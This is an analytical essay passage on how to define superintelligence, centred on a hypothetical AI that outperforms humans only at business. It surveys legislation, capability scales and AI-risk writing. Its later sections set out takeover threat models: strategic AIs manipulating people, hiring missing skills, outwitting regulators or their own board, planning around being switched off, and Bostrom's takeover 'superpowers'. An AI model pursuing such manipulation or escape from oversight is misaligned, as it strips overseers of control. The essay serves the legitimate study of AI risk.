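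It is harder to say whether the system performs well enough across most domains, because the bill requires an AI only to *match* human performance and doesn't specify which humans. A business-only system that was exactly average outside business would meet a standard based on average people, who would also make poor doctors and write bad software. It would fall short of competent professionals in nearly every field but its own.

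The system probably fails the self-modification requirement in either case, since it can't improve its own code. A lawyer might argue that it could hire programmers to do so, but the bill requires it to modify itself "independently".

The bill's duties apply to the developer of any AI trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it is superintelligent. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that released the system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Damage to competition is the harm one would most expect from a system that outdoes every human management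 team. The bill uses its definition of superintelligence only for advice to Congress, and that advice would include options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The House Speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

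Another bill doesn't always require breadth. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second alternative reflects the view that a system need not be broad to be dangerous. Even the first might cover the business-only system, since raising money, setting prices, hiring and negotiating are arguably a broad range of tasks.

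The sponsors' definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is stricter, because it requires an AI to exceed human performance across "most domains" unless it could destroy or disempower humanity. The business-only system would not meet that standard of breadth. The difference between "a broad range" and "most" would matter a great deal to a developer, since some violations carry up to twenty years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

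Official usage may soon be even looser. Common Dreams also reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which would extend the term to all AI, including spam filters.

### The missing list of domains

The main objection to requiring breadth is that there is no agreement on which domains "virtually all" refers to or how much each one counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. The paper takes the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tests it against six approaches to defining AGI. The claim passed under one approach and failed under three.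 A fifth gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth rejects yes-or-no verdicts. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally means little, but it illustrates how the same facts can lead to opposite conclusions.

Requiring breadth can also exclude a system because of weaknesses that don't matter. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A human can easily see that the game is a draw, but the engine evaluates it as clearly winning for White. A program that no human can beat is therefore still worse than humans at judging some positions. By the same reasoning, a machine that surpassed everyone at physics, medicine, war and business might not count as superintelligence because it was worse than humans at telling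 jokes.

People who agree on the list of abilities and their weights can still disagree about how to combine the scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores systems on ten abilities, including planning, memory, social coordination, embodiment and economic output. It combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the total.

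Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary weighted average can reverse a ranking. In the earlier invented example, the business-only system (0.95 in business, 0.1 elsewhere) tied with a human (0.5 in both) under the ordinary average when business had a weight of 0.47. With a geometric mean, the system's total is 0.95^*w* × 0.1^(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight of business, and it ties with the human only at a weight of about 0.71. At a weight of 0.6, the ordinary average puts the system ahead, but the geometric mean puts it behind, with 0.39 to the human's 0.50. A single score of zero also makes a geometric mean zero, unless the rules set a minimum score, so a system without a body could get a total of zero because it lacks embodiment.

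Genewein and colleagues answer the complaint about vagueness by treating intelligence as a continuum. They see no need for an exact threshold as long as there is a significant gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Chess supports their position. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that there was no exact day on which chess programs reached human level, but they had passed it by the time they could crush the world champion. Treating intelligence as a continuum is a good answer to the question of exactly how many domains are enough, but a weaker one to the problem of weights, because a very uneven system has no definite place on a continuum until someone decides how much each ability counts.

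However, Bostrom's definition can exclude the business-only system without weighting the domains. In an average, a high score in one field makes up for low scores in others, but a system can't satisfy "virtually all domains" by being exceptionally good at one of them. The business-only system would qualify only if the domains of interest left out medicine, chemistry, mathematics, engineering and software, and no sensible list omits all of those. The word "virtually" does allow a few gaps. If the point of breadth is to leave humans no advantage they can use, the definition should allow only gaps that give them no such advantage. A machine that was better than humans at everything except telling jokes would meet that standard, but a machine that can't do chemistry or write good software depends on people who can.

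The operator version could try to close those gaps by hiring experts in every field. If its staff counted as part of the system, it would perform at expert level in all of them, which Genewein and colleagues say is arguably a form of superintelligence. But by that reasoning a large university would already be superintelligent, and they say a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of human experts.

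## The view that a system can be superintelligent in one field

Bostrom's main definition excludes the business-only system, but he also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025) describes these as AI systems that vastly surpass humans in particular cognitive domains but are no use outside them. Its examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later program that reached superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. On this view the business-only system is superintelligent *in business*, and the qualifier means that people shouldn't expect it to be good at other fields, such as chemistry.

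The word "vastly" also matters, because the system can win the ten-year contest by a small margin. Its firm only has to end up worth more than its rival most of the time. If the firm usually finished 2% ahead, the system would be superhuman at business but would not vastly surpass human managers. If the firm usually finished ten times as valuable as its rival, the system would be a clear case of domain-specific superintelligence. The definition of the test case doesn't specify the size of the lead, so the system could be closer to either.

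Erler and Müller focus mainly on AI that gives advice. They discuss a proposal for a moral adviser that would be better informed than any human expert, and note that it could be superhuman at moral reasoning without being general. They argue that if such an adviser is possible, so are advisers on professional and financial success, since it isn't clear that these subjects require more complex reasoning than morality does. Such advisers are close to the adviser version of the business-only system. Erler and Müller leave open whether these systems would last long before something broader replaced them, because some people might expect AGI to follow soon after.

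### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, grade narrow and general systems separately but use the same scale for both. Above a bottom level for things that aren't AI, the scale has five grades:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
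- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults.
- Superhuman: better than all humans.

"Levels of AGI" includes Stockfish and AlphaFold among its examples of "superhuman narrow AI". It grades Deep Blue only as a virtuoso, so its top grade is harder to reach than the label Erler and Müller give Deep Blue.

The business-only system would get two grades. As a narrow system it is superhuman, if usually beating every human team is enough for that grade. As a general system it is at best emerging, the grade Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT, because it is no better than an average person at most other work. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for general systems with the top grade. Bostrom's looser term can therefore apply to a system that their stricter one excludes, without any disagreement about what the system can do.

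### Humans as specialists

Requiring a superintelligence to be general makes most sense if humans are general too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and left them poor at nearly everything else, and that people feel general because they don't notice what they can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, though it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than most.

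Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk rejected this argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That reply is correct, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's definition, which concerns domains of *interest*, not every problem a computer could pose. Humanity as a whole has experts in all the domains people care about. The argument works better for individuals. A surgeon may know little law or chemistry and still be brilliant at surgery. Likewise, being bad at chemistry would be an odd reason to deny the business-only system credit for its management.

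Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. If a developer spreads a fixed budget over more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another. They conclude that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. By the same reasoning, a developer who wanted the best possible manager would build something like the business-only system.

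But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the fields people work in have a lot in common. Careful reading, for example, helps in law, medicine and business. The paper accepts that learning one task can help with related ones, and that a broad system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one.

The paper proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal of AI research, which it defines as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that they can't. Despite the paper's title, this goal is not a specialist system. The measure of progress is how quickly a system learns something new. A system could therefore qualify before it had learned any chemistry, as long as it could learn to outperform chemists. The business-only system would fail if it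 remained poor at chemistry however much training it received. LeCun, one of the paper's authors, applied a similar standard when he compared self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive.

The paper therefore supports the claim that narrow systems can be extremely powerful better than it supports calling them superintelligent. It also doesn't specify which tasks are useful enough to count, so it needs a list of important tasks, just as Bostrom's definition needs a list of domains.

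### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the usual view that AI advances along a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, even within one field.

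Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. These programs identify most pictures correctly, but someone who knows how can make them give absurd answers by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

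The business-only system might make similar mistakes. It could foresee a price war a year ahead and then approve a slogan that most teenagers would find ridiculous. One such blunder wouldn't show that it was bad at business, but its skill there might not extend to anything else.

On this account, both a plain yes and a plain no are hard to defend. To say that the system is more or less intelligent than a human, someone has to divide mental work into types of task, weight them and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one model might produce a precise-looking score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would produce a very different one. The earlier toy example showed how much depends on the weights. The division into tasks matters just as much. If the domains are business, medicine, chemistry, mathematics, engineering and software, the business-only system beats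 humans in one out of six, or 17%. If someone instead splits business into choosing markets, raising money, setting prices, hiring, negotiating and anticipating rivals, and the system is superhuman at each, it beats humans in six out of eleven, or 55%, although its abilities haven't changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reason to reject the claim that the business-only system is less intelligent than a person. But one can still say that it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, because that definition doesn't depend on how domains are weighted, and six domains out of eleven is far short of "virtually all".

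They would prefer to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think AI is much more likely to produce what Schneider calls "hyperintelligence", a category that includes both superintelligence and savant systems, than to produce a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. The business-only system would count as hyperintelligent because it is a savant system.

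### Claims that superintelligence is close or already here

Companies have begun to use the word "superintelligence" for single fields. In 2025 Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its best version was right 85.5% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for 21 practising doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, so they were a weaker comparison than a hospital would be. The test also covered only diagnosis, while medicine includes surgery, treatment and persuading patients to take their medication.

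Harmonic, a start-up that says it is building "mathematical superintelligence", reported in 2025 that its system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and had written proofs that a computer could check. This was enough for a gold medal, but some of the pupils solved all six.

Both companies were describing a goal, and neither result shows performance far above the best humans across a whole field. The business equivalent would be an AI that set prices better than a group of managers who weren't allowed to consult anyone. That would be impressive, but it would be little evidence of who would win the ten-year contest.

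The economics writer Noah Smith goes further in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that people a hundred years ago would have counted fast calculation and memorisation as part of intelligence, but that once computers surpassed humans at both, people began to use the word for what machines still couldn't do. Computers helped to prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s by checking a very large number of cases. Smith says AI can now do most kinds of mental work that only humans used to do. He admits that people are still better at some things, but points out that animals are better than people at some things too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart far better than he can.

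The comparison with animals shows that one mind can be far more capable than another without being better at everything, but it doesn't show that AI's remaining weaknesses are as harmless as a poor ear for sounds. In the Asia Times version of his essay, Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and fully automated production of AI, though he says he might be wrong. Each of these conditions would remove a way in which AI still depends on people, and humans don't depend on chimpanzees in any comparable way.

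Smith's argument is also about systems that can do most kinds of mental work, which a business-only system can't. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about current AI and still deny that a business-only system is superintelligent.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

The US government now uses the term "Super Intelligence" without requiring a system to be better than humans at anything. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in most official documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order's stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. A week earlier,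 Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times also describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean anything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. An AI that outperforms humans only at business easily meets this definition, but so does a program that recommends films.

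The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for federal law. The adviser must also say whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the definition in law. When it was published on 2 November, "Super Intelligence" and "AI" still meant the same thing.

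Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. If Congress passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy would have to advise Congress on "artificial superintelligence" in the bill's much stricter sense, while using "Super Intelligence" for every AI system in its ordinary reports.

This usage does not support the idea of domain-specific superintelligence, which requires performance far above the human level in at least one field. It does show how easily people can use the word without any reference to performance.

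### Whether a calculator would qualify

In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom explains why he reserves the unqualified word "superintelligence" for broad systems. He notes that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and calculators are better at arithmetic, but says the additional "profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace humans "across the board". A calculator vastly surpasses people at arithmetic and is useless for anything else, so it seems to be a domain-specific superintelligence, just as Deep Blue is.

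One possible reply is to accept that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. "Arithmetical superintelligence" is a silly name for a calculator, but it misleads nobody, because everyone knows how little arithmetic covers. However, people drop qualifiers. If a company truthfully advertised "business superintelligence", headlines would probably leave out "business", and readers would then assume that the system could also do science and medicine.

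Not every task calls for intelligence. If intelligence means achieving goals in varied situations, a calculator has very little of it, since it carries out the same few operations whatever the circumstances. Running a firm requires predicting what other people will do and choosing among actions nobody has listed in advance. That is a good reason to call an AI that outperforms humans only at business superintelligent in its field, if its lead is large enough, but not to call a calculator superintelligent at arithmetic. Chess is harder to classify, because it requires planning against an opponent but has fixed rules and a single goal.

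Some writers on AI risk think defending the strict meaning is a waste of effort. They argue that most systems people will want to discuss in the next few years are fairly general and better than humans at some things, and that "superintelligence" is an obvious word for them. On this view, anyone with a more specific concept should give it a name too clumsy for casual use. One suggestion is "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI much smarter than all of humanity put together. "Transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society radically, is an earlier term of this kind.

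Others see no reason to give up a word with an established meaning just because people misuse it in advertising and on social media. They can point out that the meaning of a new term may change in the same way. But the US government already applies the word to all AI, which makes the strict meaning hard to rely on, so a writer who means Bostrom's concept now has to say so.

The term "overwhelming superintelligence" has a different problem, because an AI's ability to overwhelm people depends partly on their defences. A system that could overwhelm a careless society might be manageable for a well-prepared one. Critics of the term have suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead, which describes what the system could do without specifying how broad its abilities would have to be.

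## The view that strategic ability is what matters

A definition that requires broad ability can exclude machines that would be a serious threat. The LessWrong essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* instead proposes judging an AI by whether it could outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs.

A machine that is poor at medicine, chemistry and mathematics doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but some writers think it could be as dangerous as a machine with broader abilities if it were good enough at dealing with people. On this view, the ability that matters is getting results with and against other people, because whoever has it can get others to supply most other skills. Few generals could design a radar set, for example, and a president doesn't need to know how to fly the presidential aircraft.

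### Strategically superhuman agents

The LessWrong user benwr sets out this position in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025). He wants people who worry about AI to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills this takes depend on the circumstances, and he thinks that world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have them. At present they include at least the following:

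- Modelling and predicting the world accurately in some broad domain, especially individual people and groups.
- Social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions.
- Planning and acquiring resources over several years, and adjusting plans as situations change.

The business-only system needs all of these to win the ten-year contest. It is also close to what benwr fears most, since he names attempts to build "CEO-bots", "general-bots" and "president-bots" as the most likely source of strategically superhuman agents.

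He claims that AI agents will pose no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final, until they reach the human level at strategy, and that the risk will probably follow soon afterwards. People could build such agents safely either by giving them goals compatible with human interests or by working out what they are capable of and enforcing limits on it. If anyone built one without doing either, benwr would consider humanity to have lost, even if nobody died that day. From then on, people would be "more like pawns than players", and once machines could do the physical work, humans would probably be left without the resources to survive. In a later comment, Mohsen proposes a third way, building agents that are unsure what people want and therefore ask permission and defer to them, though this is arguably a method of giving an agent compatible goals.

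If this view is right, breadth of ability would be a poor warning sign. A machine better than the best human in every domain would also be the best strategist, but benwr points out that it would have many irrelevant abilities too, some of which might be harder to build than strategic ones. A government that waited for such a machine before taking precautions might therefore act too late.

Other writers on AI risk also consider systems that aren't fully general. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, discusses "crucial capabilities" that could lead to catastrophe and could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Carlsmith's case for danger doesn't depend on superintelligence either. He deliberately set his threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be threatening, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient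 for danger. An AI gaining power is also different from humans losing it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that most of the discussion has tried to establish the first and neglected the second. For example, an AI could own a tenth of the world's companies while people still ran the courts, the police and the army.

### Hiring the missing skills

The main reason to think that strategic ability can make up for a lack of breadth is that an AI can get people to do what it does badly. In Benwr's example, an AI that is very bad at turning a physical Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve it. The same applies to any skill that people will sell, provided that the AI can earn money and win people over.

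Suppose the operator version runs a battery company. A rival sues the company over a patent, its product is falling behind, and it needs a new factory.

The legal work is the easiest to buy. Law firms sell their services to anyone who can pay, and most clients who win in court know little law. A lawyer may still refuse to help a client break the law, so it is much easier to hire one for a defence than for help with a crime.

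The system can also buy scientific work, but only work that human scientists can do. If no chemist knows how to double a battery's capacity, the system can pay for the research and wait, whereas a machine that was superhuman at chemistry might find the answer itself.

If the system hires contractors to build a factory, they will take about as long as they would for anyone else. Any electrician or crane driver can also resign, talk to a journalist or obey a court order. The system would avoid these risks if it had the skills itself, which is why benwr treats the arrival of machines that can replace human labour as such an important step.

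Some people may not want to deal with the system. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that an extremely capable AI could be a less desirable accountant than a human, because a client can be sure that the human isn't clever enough to hack the accounts but can't be sure of this with the AI. Similarly, a supplier who knew that the business-only system outmanoeuvred everyone it negotiated with might demand payment in advance or refuse to negotiate. The adviser version would have less trouble, since suppliers would be dealing with its human board.

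Rivals can hire the same experts, so hiring can only bring the system level with them in the areas where it is weak. That may be enough in business, where the better strategist should then usually win. It would help less against a whole society, which would still have all the experts the system had not hired.

### Judging work it could not do

A buyer also has to know whether the work is any good. Human chief executives constantly face this problem, since hardly any of them could check a chemist's synthesis, a structural engineer's load calculations and a tax lawyer's opinion. Firms protect themselves in ways that don't require them to do the work. They ask for a second opinion, order a small batch first, hold back part of the payment until the product works, and insist on a warranty so that the supplier pays if it fails. If a laboratory claims its battery survives a thousand charges, a firm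 can pay another laboratory to charge one a thousand times.

Second opinions help most when the experts make different mistakes. If three chemists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if all three learned the same mistaken theory, consulting three is no better than consulting one.

Over time, a buyer can also learn whom to trust without learning the subject. A commenter on AI-risk researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions the weighted majority algorithm. In a simple version, the buyer starts by giving every expert equal weight, follows the weighted vote, and halves an expert's weight after each wrong answer. An expert who has made three more mistakes than a colleague counts for an eighth as much. The method works well for monthly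 sales forecasts, because there are many similar questions and the answers soon become known. It is of little use for deciding whether to spend ten years and most of the firm's money on a new kind of battery.

Another commenter objects that good answers from separate experts don't make a plan. Someone organising an expedition like Columbus's has to divide his time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and a specialist in one of these tasks can't say how much time the others deserve. This objection is strong against a machine assembled from narrow predictors but much weaker against the business-only system, because dividing time and money among competing needs is a large part of running a firm, which the system by definition does better than any human team.

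A system that hires experts for what it can't do itself would struggle most with work whose faults stay hidden for years. Human managers are no better at judging such work, so the system could still outcompete them, but hired expertise would be less reliable than its own.

The adviser version has the same problem in reverse, because its board has to judge strategic advice that no member could have produced. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) suggests several checks, including testing arguments for consistency, demanding detailed justification for surprising claims, and measuring how well the adviser forecasts. It also compares relying on an AI strategist with relying on electrical engineers, whose work few computer users understand. This comparison is a little too reassuring, because users notice within minutes that a computer doesn't work, while a board might need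 most of a decade to find out that a strategy was bad.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that might be particularly important for an AI trying to take control of the world. The table uses the summaries from *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to his book, and adds an estimate of how the business-only system would do at each.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Business-only system |
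|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own intelligence | Poor without hired AI researchers |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | Better than any human team in business, unknown in war and politics |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, influencing what people do | Good at negotiating and recruiting |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control | Poor |
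| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Poor |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Better than any human team |

The system may have no superpowers in Bostrom's sense, even though it looks well equipped. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Winning the ten-year contest shows only that the system's firm usually beats one excellent rival, which is far easier than outperforming every other firm combined.

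A business-only system couldn't gain most of the other five superpowers by hiring people. If it employed a tenth of the world's weapons engineers, the other nine-tenths would still work for someone else. Intelligence amplification is the most likely exception, because a small group of researchers might build an AI that surpassed everyone. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggests that a lot of money and ordinary human persuasiveness would probably be enough to get AI researchers to help. Economic productivity could then lead to the other five superpowers. But the researchers might well have to build a new AI, and the business-only system, which can't do AI research, would struggle to ensure that the new one shared its goals.

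Bostrom also thinks that an AI would need surprisingly little ability to take over much of the accessible universe eventually, if it were patient, alert to catastrophic risks and had no opponents. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. This supports the emphasis on strategy, since it implies that opponents are the main obstacle and that overcoming them takes strategic ability.

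### One overwhelming advantage

In the same 2014 essay, Armstrong considers what would follow if general intelligence were much harder to build than people assume. He imagines three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and defines a system's power as the product of the three scores. A low score in any one kind therefore greatly reduces a system's power, which fits his view that a being with very little of one kind would lose to a more rounded one. He then supposes that the following systems would take equal effort to build.

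| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided system is the most powerful, even though balance is an advantage in the formula. Armstrong concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind. A system that is superb with people but weak at science would fit that description, and the business-only system roughly fits it too.

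The numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the result. If the lopsided system scored 3 instead of 5 in its weak areas, its power would be 900, less than the balanced system's. Meeting the bare minimum in weak areas is therefore as important as having an overwhelming advantage in strong ones. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry.

He also assumes that different kinds of intelligence are hard to combine. In his example, combining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) and a spatial specialist (5, 100, 5) in one brain produces a mediocre (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. The substitution argument depends on almost the opposite assumption. If a social specialist could hire spatial and scientific specialists and combine their skills so well that the firm scored 100 in everything, its power would be a million. Both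 arguments can hold only if skills are hard to combine within one machine but easy to combine within an organisation. Large firms do employ very different specialists, which is some evidence that organisations can combine skills easily, but as Armstrong notes, institutions also have blind spots and weaknesses.

In the replies, someone objects that a narrow intelligence can try only one way of taking over a society, while a general one can search through many. This applies less to the business-only system, which can pay for many different attempts. But if a government froze its funds, the system would have few other skills to use.

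### Whether business skill can be narrow

A program could make a billion dollars and still be nearly as narrow as Deep Blue, with no model of what a company is. Suppose a trading algorithm earns one cent on every $100 of shares it trades. It would make a billion dollars after trading $10 trillion, or $40 billion a day for 250 trading days. It would only have to predict prices a moment ahead and then buy or sell, and it would get feedback on each prediction almost immediately.

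A company that makes hearing aids has to do more than design the device. It has to decide whether customers care more about size or battery life, and it needs audiologists to recommend the device and insurers to pay for it. Once the device sells well, a competitor may halve its prices, another may sue over a patent, and a regulator may ask for a further trial. Each of these problems depends on what particular people want and what they will do next. A system that can design, sell and defend a product against established competitors therefore needs good models of people, law and rivals.

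Participants in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion disagreed about how dangerous a trading AI would be. One feared that it might accumulate trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another answered that people would sooner close the stock markets and make traders sign papers in person than let one trader dominate the markets. An algorithm that has only price data would not predict that response. The business-only system probably would, because running a business includes anticipating regulators, and it might lobby them or grow more slowly to avoid alarming them. One participant was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, since it would be able to deal with the physical world.

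Business skill, in the sense the ten-year contest requires, has a narrow purpose but draws on broad knowledge. An AI that can work out how to outwit a competitor is close to noticing that it could outwit a regulator or its own board. A firm can beat its competitors honestly by selling a better product, with courts enforcing its contracts. Outwitting a regulator or board would be harder, partly because a government can change the law or seize the firm.

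This broad knowledge would probably give the operator version what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A system has it if it plans using a model of the world that can predict, about as well as humans can, such things as what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only the Go board. An AI that runs a firm and pays for its own computers would have to consider computing power when budgeting and the possibility of being switched off when planning for emergencies.

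An AI adviser is a less certain case. Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions can count as a planning agent, but only if it chooses its answers to promote its own objectives. A system that just writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify.

The least realistic part of the business-only system is therefore that it excels only at business. An AI that could calm a strike, win over a sceptical regulator and spot a dishonest partner would probably be a good diplomat as well. It could still be bad at chemistry and surgery, but it would likely be better than an average person at politics, and perhaps at war.

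### A good engineer and a bad strategist

AI might become good at technical work long before it becomes good at strategy. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) gives one reason to expect this, which is that nobody finds out for years whether a long-term strategy has worked. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement despite that delay, but AI companies have far less time.

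The other is that humans may be much worse engineers than they realise. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads, because mental arithmetic was no use to their ancestors. Lee suspects that engineering is similar. Once someone had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it, so evolution did little to favour inventors. If so, machines might overtake people at engineering fairly easily.

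Seth Herd, in a reply to Lee, doubts the first reason. He argues that people get most of their wisdom from stories of how others succeeded or failed, and an AI can read those much faster than people can. Lee accepts the point but thinks the benefit of reading more of them levels off, since people prefer to tell surprising stories and leave out details that contradict their beliefs. In business, for example, founders who made a fortune are more likely to write memoirs than those who did the same things and went bankrupt.

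Benwr says that an AI that improved itself through very fast research might in principle never become superhuman at strategy, because it would learn about humans almost entirely from records, without dealing with them in real time. He doesn't find this plausible. Present AI systems are stronger at proofs than at planning, which fits Lee's prediction better so far.

An AI that was brilliant at engineering but had poor judgement could still be dangerous. Lee suggests that an AI able to build self-replicating machines might take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot. It might also build a second AI that was a much better strategist and, because of the first AI's mistakes, had the wrong goals. Lee still expects that people would have a better chance of controlling a poor strategist than a good one.

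If money can make up for a lack of engineering skill, a sufficiently powerful invention might make up for a lack of strategy. This is a problem for benwr's claim that existential risk from AI agents will come no sooner than human-level strategy. He could reply that an AI able to overwhelm everyone with its machines is, in practice, better than any human group at real-world strategic action. But "strategic" would then mean little more than "able to win", and would no longer identify which ability to watch for. Carlsmith avoids this difficulty by listing research, engineering and hacking alongside strategy as dangerous abilities.

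### Ability and resources

One critic of benwr, who also wrote the essay on AI intellectuals, imagines a small agent on a laptop that has little money and achieves little with it. Nobody has given the agent compatible goals or limited its capabilities, so by benwr's account humanity would already have lost, which is absurd. The critic expects strategic AI agents to have only a limited advantage at first, partly because people will use many other AI tools.

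Benwr replies that his definition concerns strategic action, which depends on an agent's situation, rather than skill at strategic reasoning. An AI sealed inside a simulated world has no strategic power, however well it reasons. The agent on the laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. People don't need to limit agents obviously much weaker than themselves. The critic still doubts that even the most capable groups have much power without large resources, but agrees that an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

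Including resources deals with the laptop case, but it makes the definition measure a system's position as well as its ability. The same program would be strategically superhuman with $10 billion but not with $10,000, even though its ability hadn't changed. The operator version would meet the definition only once its firm had grown powerful enough, which might mean rivaling governments and armies as well as other firms. This makes the definition more useful for judging danger than for deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

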